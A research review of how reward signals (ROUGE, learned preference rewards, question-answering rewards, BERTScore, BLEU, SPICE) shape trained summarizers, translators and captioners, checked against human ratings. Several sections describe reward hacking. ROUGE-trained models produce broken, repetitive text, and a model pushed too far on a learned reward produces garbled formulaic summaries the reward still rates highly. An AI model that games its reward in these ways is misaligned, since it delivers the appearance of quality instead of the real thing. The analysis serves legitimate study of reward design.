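Böhm and colleagues attribute ExtAbsRL's high ROUGE score to its longer summaries. The random summarizer that Sun and colleagues tested gained about 0.12 ROUGE-1 points per extra word, and less in longer summaries. At that rate, 11 extra tokens would add at most 1.3 points, so length could explain most, but probably not all, of ExtAbsRL's 1.5-point lead over Refresh. Longer summaries may also have received lower ratings from readers, since the raters had to consider conciseness.

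Another possible reason for the low rating is repetition. Four of ExtAbsRL's 30 summaries contained redundant sentences, while the other two systems never included the same sentence twice. Those four averaged 1.2, but without them ExtAbsRL's average would rise only from 1.66 to about 1.73, still far below Refresh. Readers evidently disliked the repetition, but most of the gap must come from summaries without it.

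### Changing the reward inside one system

The second test comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward. Böhm and colleagues trained the sentence selector of the full ExtAbsRL, which includes rewriting, once with the original ROUGE rewards and once with the learned reward. Three people rated the summaries of 20 stories, this time also considering grammar and faithfulness to the story.

| Reward for the sentence selector | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Average rating | Preferred | Summaries with redundant sentences |
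|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% | 6 of 20 |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% | 2 of 20 |

The learned reward lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.7 points and raised the rating by 0.45. The sample is small, but readers fairly clearly preferred the new version, choosing it for 15 stories and the old one for 3. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. With only three raters, though, a shared taste could account for some of the preference. The drop in redundant summaries from 6 to 2 could easily be chance.

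If that drop is real, the way the system rewards each sentence may explain it better than ROUGE itself. ExtAbsRL gets a reward after each sentence. In the original version, this is the ROUGE-L between the new sentence and the corresponding reference sentence, regardless of what the summary already contains, so a sentence that repeats an earlier one can still get a good reward. Only the final reward, ROUGE-1 for the whole summary, accounts for the repetition. Böhm and colleagues changed both the score and the rule, rewarding each sentence by how much it improved the learned score of the summary so far. Under this rule, a repeated sentence should get little reward. Rewarding each sentence by how much it improved the summary's ROUGE score would show how much of the benefit came from the new rule.

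They also made the new version stop adding sentences once the summary reached 1.2 times the length of the reference. They chose this limit because the original summaries were about that long, so length should not distort the comparison. But the limit gives the new version information about the length of each story's reference, which the old version did not have.

The test cannot show whether a better reward prevents broken sentences, because neither reward affects the wording. ExtAbsRL's rewriter learns by maximum likelihood alone, and Chen and Bansal left it unchanged during reinforcement learning to protect fluency, so its mistakes remain whatever the reward. In one story, the boxer Manny Pacquiao promises to be on time after Floyd Mayweather turned up late for a workout, but the summary attributes the promise to Mayweather.

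Chen and Bansal's approach is itself a remedy, because it lets ROUGE influence which facts go into the summary but not how the sentences are written. Adding the ROUGE reward raised ROUGE-1 from 38.38 to 40.04. In their reader test on 100 stories, people judged the final system more readable than an earlier summarizer 133 times, less readable 128 times and equal 39 times. They didn't ask readers to compare the system with and without the reward, but there is no sign of the collapse in readability that Paulus and colleagues saw when they trained the choice of every word on ROUGE alone.

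### Rewarding summaries that answer questions

Scialom and colleagues built their reward on the idea that a good summary should answer questions about the article. Their program makes each question by blanking out a name in a sentence from the article, as in "___ missed the start of the Grand Prix". A question-answering model then looks for the answer in the summary. One score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the right one. The other, the confidence score, is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Neither score needs a reference summary. Scialom and colleagues expected the scores to reflect readability to some extent, because a model trained on normal English should have trouble finding answers in garbled text.

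In the ratings from Paulus and colleagues, the confidence score correlated with readability at 0.33 and with relevance at 0.31, compared with 0.13 and 0.18 for ROUGE-L. However, the comparison is biased against ROUGE because a third of those summaries came from the model trained on ROUGE-L alone, which scored high on ROUGE but wrote broken sentences. No model had yet been trained to raise the confidence score, so its weaknesses could not show up in the same way.

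For the reward, they combined three scores, with weights fitted to predict the human ratings:

reward = 0.86 × ROUGE-L + 2.27 × confidence + 0.64 × answer overlap

ROUGE-L was still part of the reward. The researchers also tried a version of the reward with equal weights. They trained a separate model on each reward, starting from the same maximum-likelihood model. Three English speakers then rated summaries of 50 news stories on a scale from 1 to 10.

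| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 42.24 | 17.78 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 45.62 | 16.30 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Three scores, equal weights | 43.36 | 18.06 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Three scores, fitted weights | 42.71 | 17.81 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Human-written reference | | | 7.27 | 7.40 |

The ROUGE reward again produced the highest ROUGE-1 score and by far the worst readability. Its summaries often began well and became meaningless as they went on, as in the study by Paulus and colleagues. The drop of 4.93 points is too large for the small number of raters to matter much.

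Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, the reward with fitted weights left readability about the same and raised relevance only somewhat, by 0.39 points. The new summaries were much more readable than those of the ROUGE-trained model. Scialom and colleagues raised relevance further, to 6.80, by also training on the test stories, without their references. They could do this because the question-answering scores can be calculated from the story without a reference, but it means that the model was tested on stories it had trained on.

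This comparison probably changed more than the reward. For the question-answering rewards, Scialom and colleagues gave the reinforcement-learning and maximum-likelihood losses equal weight. They don't report the weights for the ROUGE model, only that its reward follows Paulus and colleagues, whose mixed model weighted the reinforcement-learning loss 624 times as heavily as the maximum-likelihood loss. The ROUGE model's readability score of 2.14 is even lower than the 4.18 that Paulus and colleagues found without any maximum-likelihood loss. If the ROUGE model was trained with much less weight on that loss than the other models, this alone could explain many of its broken sentences.

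Scialom and colleagues conclude from the equal weights that their reward does not need the maximum-likelihood loss to keep summaries readable. But equal weights give that loss far more influence than it has in Paulus and colleagues' mixed objective, so the experiment can't support that conclusion. Scialom and colleagues also tried the ratio of 624 to 1 with their own reward and got worse results, which suggests that the maximum-likelihood loss was still useful.

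The equal-weights version is better evidence against ROUGE because it differs from the fitted version only in the weights. ROUGE-L makes up a third of the total weight in the equal-weights version and 23% in the fitted one. Readers rated the equal-weights version a full point lower for readability. The two models' average scores on the fitted formula are nearly identical (136.43 and 136.40), so the formula doesn't reflect this difference.

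Later results also cast doubt on the high correlation with readability. *QuestEval*, by several of the same researchers, tested the 2019 question-answering metric on SummEval and found a correlation of 0.26 with relevance but −0.03 with fluency. Readers had likewise reported that training with the reward improved relevance but not readability. The earlier *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (Arumae and Liu, 2019), which made its questions from the reference, showed a similar limit. According to Böhm and colleagues, people could answer the questions accurately from its summaries but did not rate them above those from a strong system trained without reinforcement learning.

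Scialom and colleagues did not measure repetition.

### Rewarding similar meaning, without a ban on repetition

The third substitute still compares the output with a reference, but doesn't require the same words. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, Siyao Li, Deren Lei and colleagues used BERTScore, which represents each word by a vector that depends on its context, so that "drops" and "falls" have similar vectors. Recall is the average similarity between each word of the reference and the most similar word in the output. Precision is the average similarity between each word of the output and the most similar word in the reference. The reward is the F1 of the two.

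They trained models on headlines and on CNN and Daily Mail stories, starting from the same model for every reward. Unlike Paulus and colleagues, they did not block repeated sequences when generating the test summaries, because they wanted to see how much repetition the training itself left.

| Training | ROUGE-L, headlines | ROUGE-L, news stories | Repeated words, headlines | Repeated five-word sequences, news stories |
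|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 40.77 | 29.46 | not reported | not reported |
| ROUGE-L reward alone | 42.73 | 33.89 | not reported | not reported |
| ROUGE-L reward, mixed | 42.72 | 33.07 | 11.57% | 66.82% |
| BERTScore reward, mixed | 42.29 | 31.28 | 20.15% | 25.98% |
| BERTScore reward alone | 41.73 | 30.96 | 7.20% | 22.03% |

Without the ban, two thirds of the five-word sequences in the ROUGE-trained model's news summaries were repeats. So the ban in the study by Paulus and colleagues may have hidden a lot of repetition, and the mixed objective does not prevent it by itself. It is less clear that the ROUGE reward caused the repetition, because models of this kind already tended to repeat themselves on long articles after maximum-likelihood training, and there is no repetition figure for the maximum-likelihood model here.

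It isn't obvious why rewarding BERTScore reduced repetition. Siyao Li and colleagues show that adding a second "euro" to the end of a ten-word headline lowers its BERTScore from 96.63 to 95.05. But the same change also lowers ROUGE-1, from 90.0 to 85.7 by the F1 formula. If anything, BERTScore should penalize repetition less, because it lets several output words match the same reference word, and ROUGE doesn't. BERTScore's word vectors may make up for this because they depend on context. A word in a garbled loop has an odd context, which could make its vector less similar to any in a normal reference.

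Readers on a crowdsourcing platform compared the BERTScore models with the mixed ROUGE model on 500 randomly chosen items. They saw the source text but not the reference, and could declare a tie.

| BERTScore model, compared with mixed ROUGE model | Quality | Headlines: better / worse | News stories: better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Fluency | 40.2% / 19.6% | 55.8% / 28.5% |
| Mixed | Relevance | 31.0% / 25.2% | 51.1% / 34.1% |
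| Alone | Fluency | 45.4% / 28.8% | 54.0% / 31.7% |
| Alone | Relevance | 45.4% / 27.2% | 48.7% / 38.5% |

This is by far the largest reader test in the three papers, and the two mixed models provide the cleanest comparison because they share the same network, starting point and nominal reward weight. Apart from the choice of reward, only its effective strength may differ, since BERTScore and ROUGE vary by different amounts between samples. If each item was judged once, the fluency results are very unlikely to be due to chance. The mixed model's small lead in relevance on headlines is not statistically significant, although the paper describes the improvement in both fluency and relevance as significant.

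On news stories, better fluency came with much less repetition. On headlines, the mixed BERTScore model repeated words almost twice as often as the ROUGE model, but readers judged it the more fluent of the two about twice as often as the less fluent. The repetition rates for headlines are based on single words, so many of the repeats may be harmless. This kind of repetition rate evidently can't replace asking readers.

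The BERTScore reward also worked without a maximum-likelihood loss during reinforcement learning. The resulting model repeated itself least and beat the mixed ROUGE model on both datasets. By contrast, ROUGE made long summaries unreadable when Paulus and colleagues used it alone. But beating a model that repeats two thirds of its phrases doesn't show that the text is good, and readers gave no absolute ratings.

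### How far correlation predicts the result

In all three papers, readers preferred the models trained with the new reward to those trained on ROUGE. But the size of the improvement can't be predicted from how well the reward correlates with ratings of existing summaries. On SummEval with one reference, *QuestEval* reports that BERTScore has a correlation of 0.11 with fluency and 0.18 with relevance, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. BERTScore's advantage is small, and ROUGE-1 is slightly ahead of it on relevance. Yet in a well-controlled comparison, switching from ROUGE-L to BERTScore made a large difference to fluency. The two scores may rank ordinary summaries about equally badly but differ greatly in how much they reward a string of fragments.

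Neither Böhm and colleagues nor Siyao Li and colleagues asked readers to rate summaries their models wrote before reinforcement learning. Scialom and colleagues did, and their best reward made the summaries more relevant but not more readable. Much of the gain in readability over ROUGE-trained models may therefore come from avoiding the damage caused by the ROUGE reward, rather than from teaching a model to write better than it did after maximum-likelihood training.

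## Selecting ever harder for ROUGE and asking readers at each step

The reader tests so far compared finished models, so they can't show whether a ROUGE reward improves summaries for a while before it harms them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested this by selecting summaries more and more strictly for high ROUGE scores and asking people to judge the results at each step.

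The OpenAI team used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. These summaries, 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words) long, served as the references. The team trained its "supervised" models on them by maximum likelihood, and the main ones had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Paid labelers then compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and the team used almost 65,000 of these comparisons to train reward models of the kind Böhm and colleagues had used. On a sample of pairs, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

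### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling raises a score without further training. The model writes N summaries of a post by drawing words at random, a program scores them all, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. With N = 1 there is no selection, and selection gets stricter as N grows. Stiennon and colleagues tested values of N up to 2,048 for ROUGE and three reward models, always sampling from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model.

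Selecting the best of N samples reaches fewer texts than reinforcement learning does, because it can only choose among summaries the model writes. It makes any given summary at most N times as likely. If the model writes a certain string of fragments once in a billion attempts, the best of 2,048 will be that string at most about twice in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update changes the model that writes the next samples, so a phrase that was once extremely rare can become common.

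The usual measure of how far a method has moved from the original model is the KL divergence. It is the average, over texts that the new method produces, of

log(probability under the new method / probability under the original model)

For best-of-N it equals log N − (N − 1)/N.

| Method | KL divergence from the supervised model |
|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 1.2 |
| Best of 64 | 3.2 |
| Best of 512 | 5.2 |
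| Best of 2,048 | 6.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, final 1.3-billion-parameter model | 18.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, deliberately pushed too far | 250 |

Reaching a distance of 18.0 by selection would take about 180 million samples per post. Reinforcement learning moved farther than selection to reach the same average reward, but labelers found the two methods' summaries about equally good at that reward. Some of the extra movement may be drift in qualities that don't affect the reward.

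The experiment is a mild test of ROUGE because Stiennon and colleagues optimized ROUGE only through best-of-N, not reinforcement learning, and best-of-N may rarely or never reach the broken sentences that Paulus and colleagues found. Selection by ROUGE also uses the reference summary for the post the model is summarizing, which a trained model won't have in normal use.

### A curve that rises and then falls

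At each N, labelers compared the selected summaries with the references. When summaries were selected by ROUGE, the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred the selected summary rose at first and then fell. It peaked at a smaller N, and at a much lower level, than with any of the reward models. The paper plots the curves but gives no table of values.

A single before-and-after comparison would have made the conclusion depend on which N the researchers picked. ROUGE would have looked like a useful target near the peak and a harmful one well past it. The earlier experiments have the same problem, since each of their models is one point on an unknown curve.

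The shape of the curve also indicates what kind of errors ROUGE makes. Suppose a score is just a noisy measure of quality, and both are normally distributed. A score that agrees with the labelers on 57% of pairs, roughly the figure for ROUGE, then has a correlation of about 0.22 with their judgments. For a score that agrees on 66%, like the smaller reward model, the correlation is about 0.48. The expected quality of the highest-scoring summary is the correlation times its expected score, with quality and score both measured in standard deviations above average.

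| N | Expected highest score | Expected quality, correlation 0.22 | Expected quality, correlation 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.51 | 1.12 |
| 512 | 3.04 | 0.67 | 1.46 |
| 2,048 | 3.44 | 0.76 | 1.65 |

Neither quality column ever goes down. Random errors make harder selection less and less worthwhile but don't make it harmful. If the real curve falls, the summaries with the very highest ROUGE scores must be worse than those with merely high scores. This one-sided error appeared even among texts written by an ordinary model.

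Two features of the setup affect the height of the curve. First, an exact copy of the reference gets the highest possible ROUGE score, and labelers would prefer the copy to the original half the time. A perfect result for ROUGE is therefore 50%, while a reward model has no such ceiling. The ceiling may help explain the low peak, but it is unlikely to explain the fall, because even the best of 2,048 samples is probably not close enough to a copy. Second, the samples contained a fair amount of randomness, which Stiennon and colleagues found makes summaries worse. Part of the early rise may only have made up for that.

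### How often ROUGE and the labelers agree

Stiennon and colleagues also checked how often ROUGE gives the higher score to the summary a labeler prefers, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so the comparison does not depend on telling good models from bad ones.

| Model that wrote both summaries | ROUGE | Choosing the longer summary | Larger reward model | Another labeler |
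|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3 billion parameters | 57.7% | 54.4% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion | 56.9% | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| Trained on human feedback, 6.7 billion | 49.9% | 55.8% | 62.3% | 60.4% |
| Supervised on CNN and Daily Mail, 6.7 billion | 55.2% | 62.4% | 66.5% | 66.9% |

In three of the four rows, always choosing the longer summary would have done at least as well as ROUGE. On the model trained on human feedback, ROUGE did no better than chance.

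A score can lose its value in this way when the errors it detects become rare. In a made-up example, one pair of summaries in five includes one that is plainly off topic, and ROUGE scores that summary lower than the other 85% of the time. In the remaining pairs, ROUGE is right half the time. Its overall agreement with readers is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 50% = 57%. If a better model stops writing off-topic summaries, agreement drops to 50%, even though ROUGE itself has not changed.

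Once a model's summaries are better than the references, making them more like the references does not necessarily improve them. Labelers preferred the larger feedback model's summaries to the references about 70% of the time. They also preferred the feedback models' summaries to the supervised models', even though the feedback models scored slightly lower on ROUGE.

But the drop to 50% may partly reflect harder comparisons. Agreement between labelers also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, which halved their margin over chance. If ROUGE's margin had also halved, its accuracy would have been about 53.5%, and the actual 50% is less than two standard errors below that. The larger reward model lost accuracy too, but it still did clearly better than chance, even on summaries from a model trained to raise its score. It had an advantage because its training data included many comparisons between summaries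 from similar models.

### How much of the preference is length?

Labelers may have liked the feedback models' summaries partly because they were longer. According to OpenAI's post about the study, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models converged to the longest length allowed. The paper gives average summary lengths only for CNN and Daily Mail stories, which the Reddit models summarized without training on news. Labelers rated these summaries on a scale from 1 to 7.

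| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Quality | Quality gain per 100 extra characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| Reference | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| First three sentences of the story | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |

The feedback model's summaries were 38% longer than the supervised model's. To find out how much such differences matter on Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices:

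log-odds(A preferred to B) = a_A − a_B + b × log(length of A / length of B)

Each model has its own quality term a, and b captures the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero and gives an estimate of the preference at equal length. By this estimate, readers prefer the larger feedback model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time, down about 5 points from the rate without this adjustment. Length accounts for roughly a third of the model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

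The estimate of a third is rough because the formula assumes that extra length adds the same number of points for every model, which was not true on the news stories. There, the feedback model leads the supervised one by 0.84 points, with 48 more characters. Those characters account for 0.18 points, or about a fifth of the lead, at the supervised model's rate, and 0.42 points, or half, at the feedback model's rate.

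Whether to remove all of the length effect is also debatable. Labelers rated the feedback models higher on every quality, especially coverage, which is how much of the important information a summary includes. A longer summary can include more of it. Coherence, which includes grammar and ease of reading, was high for every model and left little room for gains in readability, so the main improvement on this task was in content.

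Length doesn't explain why selection by ROUGE did so badly. In pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, ROUGE scored the longer one higher 58.6% of the time, while the smaller reward model did so 52.6% of the time. Selecting for ROUGE should therefore have produced longer summaries, which labelers tended to like.

Length can matter much more in other settings. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that training language models with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over supervised models that came from using a reward learned from human preferences.

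The news ratings also show that references can be poor. Labelers rated a story's first three sentences above the reference highlights from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Stiennon and colleagues estimate that the first three sentences would still rate slightly higher if both were the same length. In 20 cases they examined with a large gap in ratings, the reference left out a key point in 13, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, and contained information that was not in the story in 10. A ROUGE reward on this dataset trains models to match such references.

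### Pushing the learned reward too far

Learned rewards also fail when models are optimized too hard against them. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models on an earlier reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for moving away from the supervised model. At first, labelers liked the summaries better. As the models moved farther away, the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising while the labelers' actual preference fell.

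The paper prints eight summaries from the model at a KL divergence of 250. One, about a tenant with a broken fridge, begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". All eight contain three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting" and the misspelling "thoght", and end in a plea for help or change. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still give the rough gist of the post.

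This failure looks different from the trailing fragments that Paulus and colleagues found with ROUGE. Here, the model uses the same garbled formula throughout its summary of every post. Measuring repetition within each summary would miss most of this, because the phrases repeat across summaries and rarely within one.

Tests of the later reward models suggest where some of these habits came from. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the references for posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't normally ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time. Training with a reward that has this bias will push a model toward adding pleas for help. The larger reward model mostly avoided that mistake, but it scored a post's title above the same title repeated twice only 58% of the time. It also undervalued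 shorter texts. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, it scored the edited version higher 66% of the time, while other people preferred that version 76% of the time.

The reward models detected errors that overlap scores handle badly. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

### GPT-3's news summaries

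By 2022, language models could summarize an article on request without any training on a dataset's references. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared a version of GPT-3 with BRIO and T0. BRIO was trained to imitate a particular dataset's references and had the best published ROUGE scores at the time. T0, like GPT-3, follows written instructions, but its training included standard summarization datasets.

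Readers saw three summaries of each article, one per system, and picked the ones they would most and least like to see when browsing the web. The 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles were new, so that no system could have trained on them. Three people judged the summaries of each article and the majority decided, with ties allowed. The ROUGE scores come from 500 older articles per dataset, since the new ones had no reference summaries.

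| System | CNN: picked as best | CNN: ROUGE-1 | BBC: picked as best | BBC: ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 31.86 | 57% | 28.78 |
| BRIO | 36% | 38.49 | 20% | 49.66 |
| T0 | 8% | 35.06 | 30% | 44.20 |

On the BBC articles, the readers' order is the exact reverse of the ROUGE order. GPT-3 and BRIO are almost 21 ROUGE points apart, and researchers had generally trusted differences of five points or more. The BBC references help explain the result because they are the articles' opening sentences, which the dataset removes from the text. A model that imitates them learns to state things that the remaining text doesn't support. Readers who picked BRIO's summary as the worst often mentioned misleading or incorrect information.

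GPT-3's summaries were 9 words longer on average, but length seems to have mattered little. Across articles, the correlation between their extra length and GPT-3's lead in votes over the runner-up was 0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for the BBC. Goyal and colleagues had the impression that GPT-3's summaries contained about as much information in more words and were easier to read. They asked readers only for overall preferences, so the study has no separate readability ratings. Tastes also varied, and all three readers agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles.

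This study shows that copying a dataset's style can greatly raise ROUGE, and that readers may prefer a different style. It did not test training a model on ROUGE.

### Does ROUGE track preferences among current models?

*References Matter* found that 79% of the recent summarization papers it surveyed used ROUGE. In the same study, three master's students rated summaries of 48 documents from 12 genres. The summaries were written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, a Qwen model, a Llama model and people. The students typically rated the models' summaries slightly higher than the human ones. ROUGE scores for individual summaries had little or no correlation with these ratings, and less than they had with ratings of the older systems in SummEval. Adding reference summaries improved the correlation for the older systems but not for the language models.

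This fits Maxime Peyrard's earlier finding, cited in the study, that automatic scores agree reasonably well on weak summaries but diverge on good ones. But ROUGE also had less variation to predict, since the four models' average fluency ratings all lay between 4.68 and 4.82 out of 5.

Comparisons between summaries avoid this problem because readers have to choose. In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) asked 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, to enter real questions from their own work. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B then summarized the abstracts of relevant papers, and each volunteer chose between the summaries. Readers clearly preferred DeepSeek, which won 73% of the decided first-round comparisons between the two models. Across 420 comparisons, agreement between ROUGE and the readers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.03 to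 0.12, depending on the version of ROUGE.

Those figures probably understate what ROUGE can do. The volunteers' questions had no reference summaries, so Cachola and colleagues used the titles of the retrieved papers, joined together, as the reference. A summary could score well by repeating titles. They also found that a summary's average ROUGE score tended to fall as they rebuilt it sentence by sentence. This is hard to reconcile with the F1 formula, because when the full summary is the reference, F1 can only rise as sentences are added. The calculation may have mixed summaries of different lengths or used another reference.

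LLM judges did no better in this study. Their agreement with readers ranged from −0.18 to 0.16, even when the prompt described the reader's background. The judges were Llama-3.3-70B, which scored some of its own summaries, and a model with 7 billion parameters, both much weaker than the best models of 2026.

Results on summaries of computer code are similar but less uniform. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review, concludes that BLEU and ROUGE often correlate weakly with human preferences. In one study it covers, people judged messages written by language models the best in 78% of cases, even against human-written ones, while the overlap scores matched their choices poorly. Another study in the review found that higher BLEU scores went with higher human ratings, and that ROUGE-L matched those ratings less well.

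When an LLM judge replaces readers, summaries that overlap less with a human-written one can even be rated better. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) had language models choose between human-written and generated summaries. The judges rarely chose the human one, and their bias toward the generated summary was strongest when the two shared few words. Training a model to raise ROUGE could therefore lower its rating from such a judge by making its summaries more like human-written ones, even if readers thought they were better.

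## The same test in translation and image captions

Summaries may be an unusually hard case for overlap scores, because two good summaries of an article can cover different facts. A translation has to convey everything in its source sentence, so two good translations usually share more words. For image captions, the standard dataset provides at least five references per image, which gives a good caption more chances to match one. In both translation and captioning, researchers have raised the scores with reinforcement learning and then asked people to judge the results.

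### Higher BLEU, unchanged ratings

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, described the neural network that Google was preparing for its translation service. They trained it with maximum likelihood until it stopped improving, then continued with a mixed objective that weighted the reward about 59 times as heavily as the maximum-likelihood loss. Because BLEU works poorly on single sentences, they used a variant called GLEU as the reward. It counts the runs of one to four words that the output shares with the reference and takes precision or recall, whichever is lower. With m matches, an output of length c and a reference of length r, this comes to

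GLEU = min(m/c, m/r) = m / max(c, r)

Under GLEU, an extra word cannot lower the score as long as the output is shorter than the reference. Beyond that length, an extra word raises the expected score only if its chance of matching is higher than the current score, whereas F1 requires a chance higher than only half the current score. GLEU therefore encourages outputs about as long as the reference and gives little reason to pad them further.

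| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, English to French, average of eight models | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| BLEU, English to German, average of eight models | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| BLEU, English to French, eight models combined | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| BLEU, English to German, eight models combined | 26.20 | 26.30 |
| Human rating, English to French, eight models combined | 4.46 | 4.44 |

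The German models had gained about 0.4 BLEU points on the development data, but the gain disappeared on the test set.

People fluent in both languages compared translations of 500 sentences side by side and scored them from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Human translations averaged 4.82 and an older, phrase-based system 3.87. Wu and colleagues suggest three reasons why the higher BLEU score did not lead to higher ratings: the sample was small, the BLEU gain was small after combining eight models, and BLEU may not match how people judge quality.

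A rough calculation supports the third reason. The first neural system scored 3.35 BLEU points higher than the phrase-based system, which scored 37.0, and its rating was 0.59 points higher. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU points should have added about 0.14 rating points. If the difference between two systems' ratings has a standard deviation of one point across sentences, which is a guess, the standard error for 500 sentences is 0.045, and a gain of 0.14 would probably have been visible. But the rate may not hold for two versions of the same system.

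Part of the BLEU gain was also available without reinforcement learning, by setting the translation program's search to favor longer candidates and candidates that cover every source word. These settings raised BLEU on the French development data from 30.3 to 31.4 before reinforcement learning, but only from 32.0 to 32.2 afterwards. Reinforcement learning therefore added 1.7 points with a plain search but only 0.8 with a well-tuned one. Wu and colleagues think the model had learned by itself not to omit or add material.

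The ratings show no sign of the sharp drop in readability that Paulus and colleagues found in long summaries. However, raters gave a single score covering both meaning and grammar, so a small gain in one could have hidden a small loss in the other. Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data because of these results.

Training on an overlap reward can also improve output in readers' judgment. *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained a model to correct ungrammatical sentences. Its reward was a different score, also called GLEU, that takes the source sentence into account. The model beat its maximum-likelihood counterpart on this score and in crowd workers' judgments. The references in this task are corrected versions of the input, so matching them comes close to what readers want.

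### Does the reward do the work?

A higher BLEU score does not prove that the model learned from the reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argued that some of the gains come from a side effect. Without a baseline, REINFORCE makes every sampled word more likely. The model most often samples the words it already favors, so those words gain the most probability, even if every output earns the same reward. The model becomes more confident in choices it would have made anyway, which the paper calls the peakiness effect.

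To test this, they trained a German-to-English model with a reward based on BLEU and then repeated the training with a constant reward of 1. The BLEU reward raised the test score from 30.31 to 30.73, and the constant reward raised it to 30.72.

They also simulated the choice of a single word from a vocabulary of 30,715, starting from a real translation model's probabilities. The correct word earned a reward of 2, the ten words that were most likely at the start earned 1, and all others earned 0. Within 100,000 updates, the correct word became the most likely only if it had started in second place. When the real model's most likely word was wrong, the correct word was outside the top three about half the time. By this account, reinforcement learning can fix few errors other than near misses.

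In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied with a test that varied how much the model still had to learn. They compared a model already trained on the kind of text used in reinforcement learning with one trained on a different kind. They ran each version of reinforcement learning three times.

| Training | BLEU, familiar text | BLEU, new kind of text |
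|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, average reward as baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training on BLEU, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |

On the new kind of text, the constant reward made the model at least as peaky as the BLEU reward did but did not improve the translations, so peakiness cannot explain the gains there. On familiar text, no method gained much more than half a point, which fits the earlier doubts about what reinforcement learning adds to a well-trained model. The results do not fit the finding that a constant reward works just as well, because Kiegeland and Kreutzer gained almost nothing from a constant reward on either kind of text.

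The two papers also report different effects from baselines. Choshen and colleagues found that the model did not learn when they subtracted a constant to make the average reward zero, and they took this as a sign that the reward was not what the model had been learning from. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that subtracting the average reward added almost two BLEU points on the new kind of text. The papers used different data and settings, and neither explains the other's result.

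The constant-reward test matters less for most of the summarization studies, because self-critical training subtracts the greedy output's score from the reward. If every output earned 1, the difference would always be zero and the model would not change. The size of the gains is more relevant. The reward helped most when the model started out poor, as the model in the headline experiment by Le and colleagues may have. Neither translation paper asked readers to judge the outputs, so the dispute is about whether the reward raises BLEU, not whether a higher BLEU score means a better translation.

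### Captions that never stop

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, trained the same captioning model on several scores, including SPICE. SPICE turns a caption into a graph of objects, their properties and the relations between them, and compares it with a graph built from the reference captions. Earlier work had found that SPICE agreed with human ratings better than any other score available at the time, even though it ignores sentence form.

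Training on SPICE alone produced long, ungrammatical captions full of repeated phrases. The caption for a photo of a fire truck ends with "a bus on the street in front of a bus on". It contains 30 words but only 13 different ones, so 57% are repeats. The maximum-likelihood model's caption for the same photo has ten words and no repeats. All four captions printed for the SPICE model are 30 words long, the length at which the program cut captions off, so the model had apparently not learned to end them.

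SPICE does little to penalize this repetition, because a caption that mentions the bus on the street three times describes the same relation as one that mentions it once. Each additional phrase might also add a relation that the references contain.

The training method is a less likely cause, because the model trained by Liu, Zhu and colleagues still learned to repeat itself when the value of each word was estimated separately. Their method completed the caption several times from each word and averaged the scores, whereas self-critical training gives every word the same credit.

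They concluded that a good metric has to give high scores to captions that people like, and only to those. SPICE gives those captions high scores, but it also gives high scores to some that people don't like.

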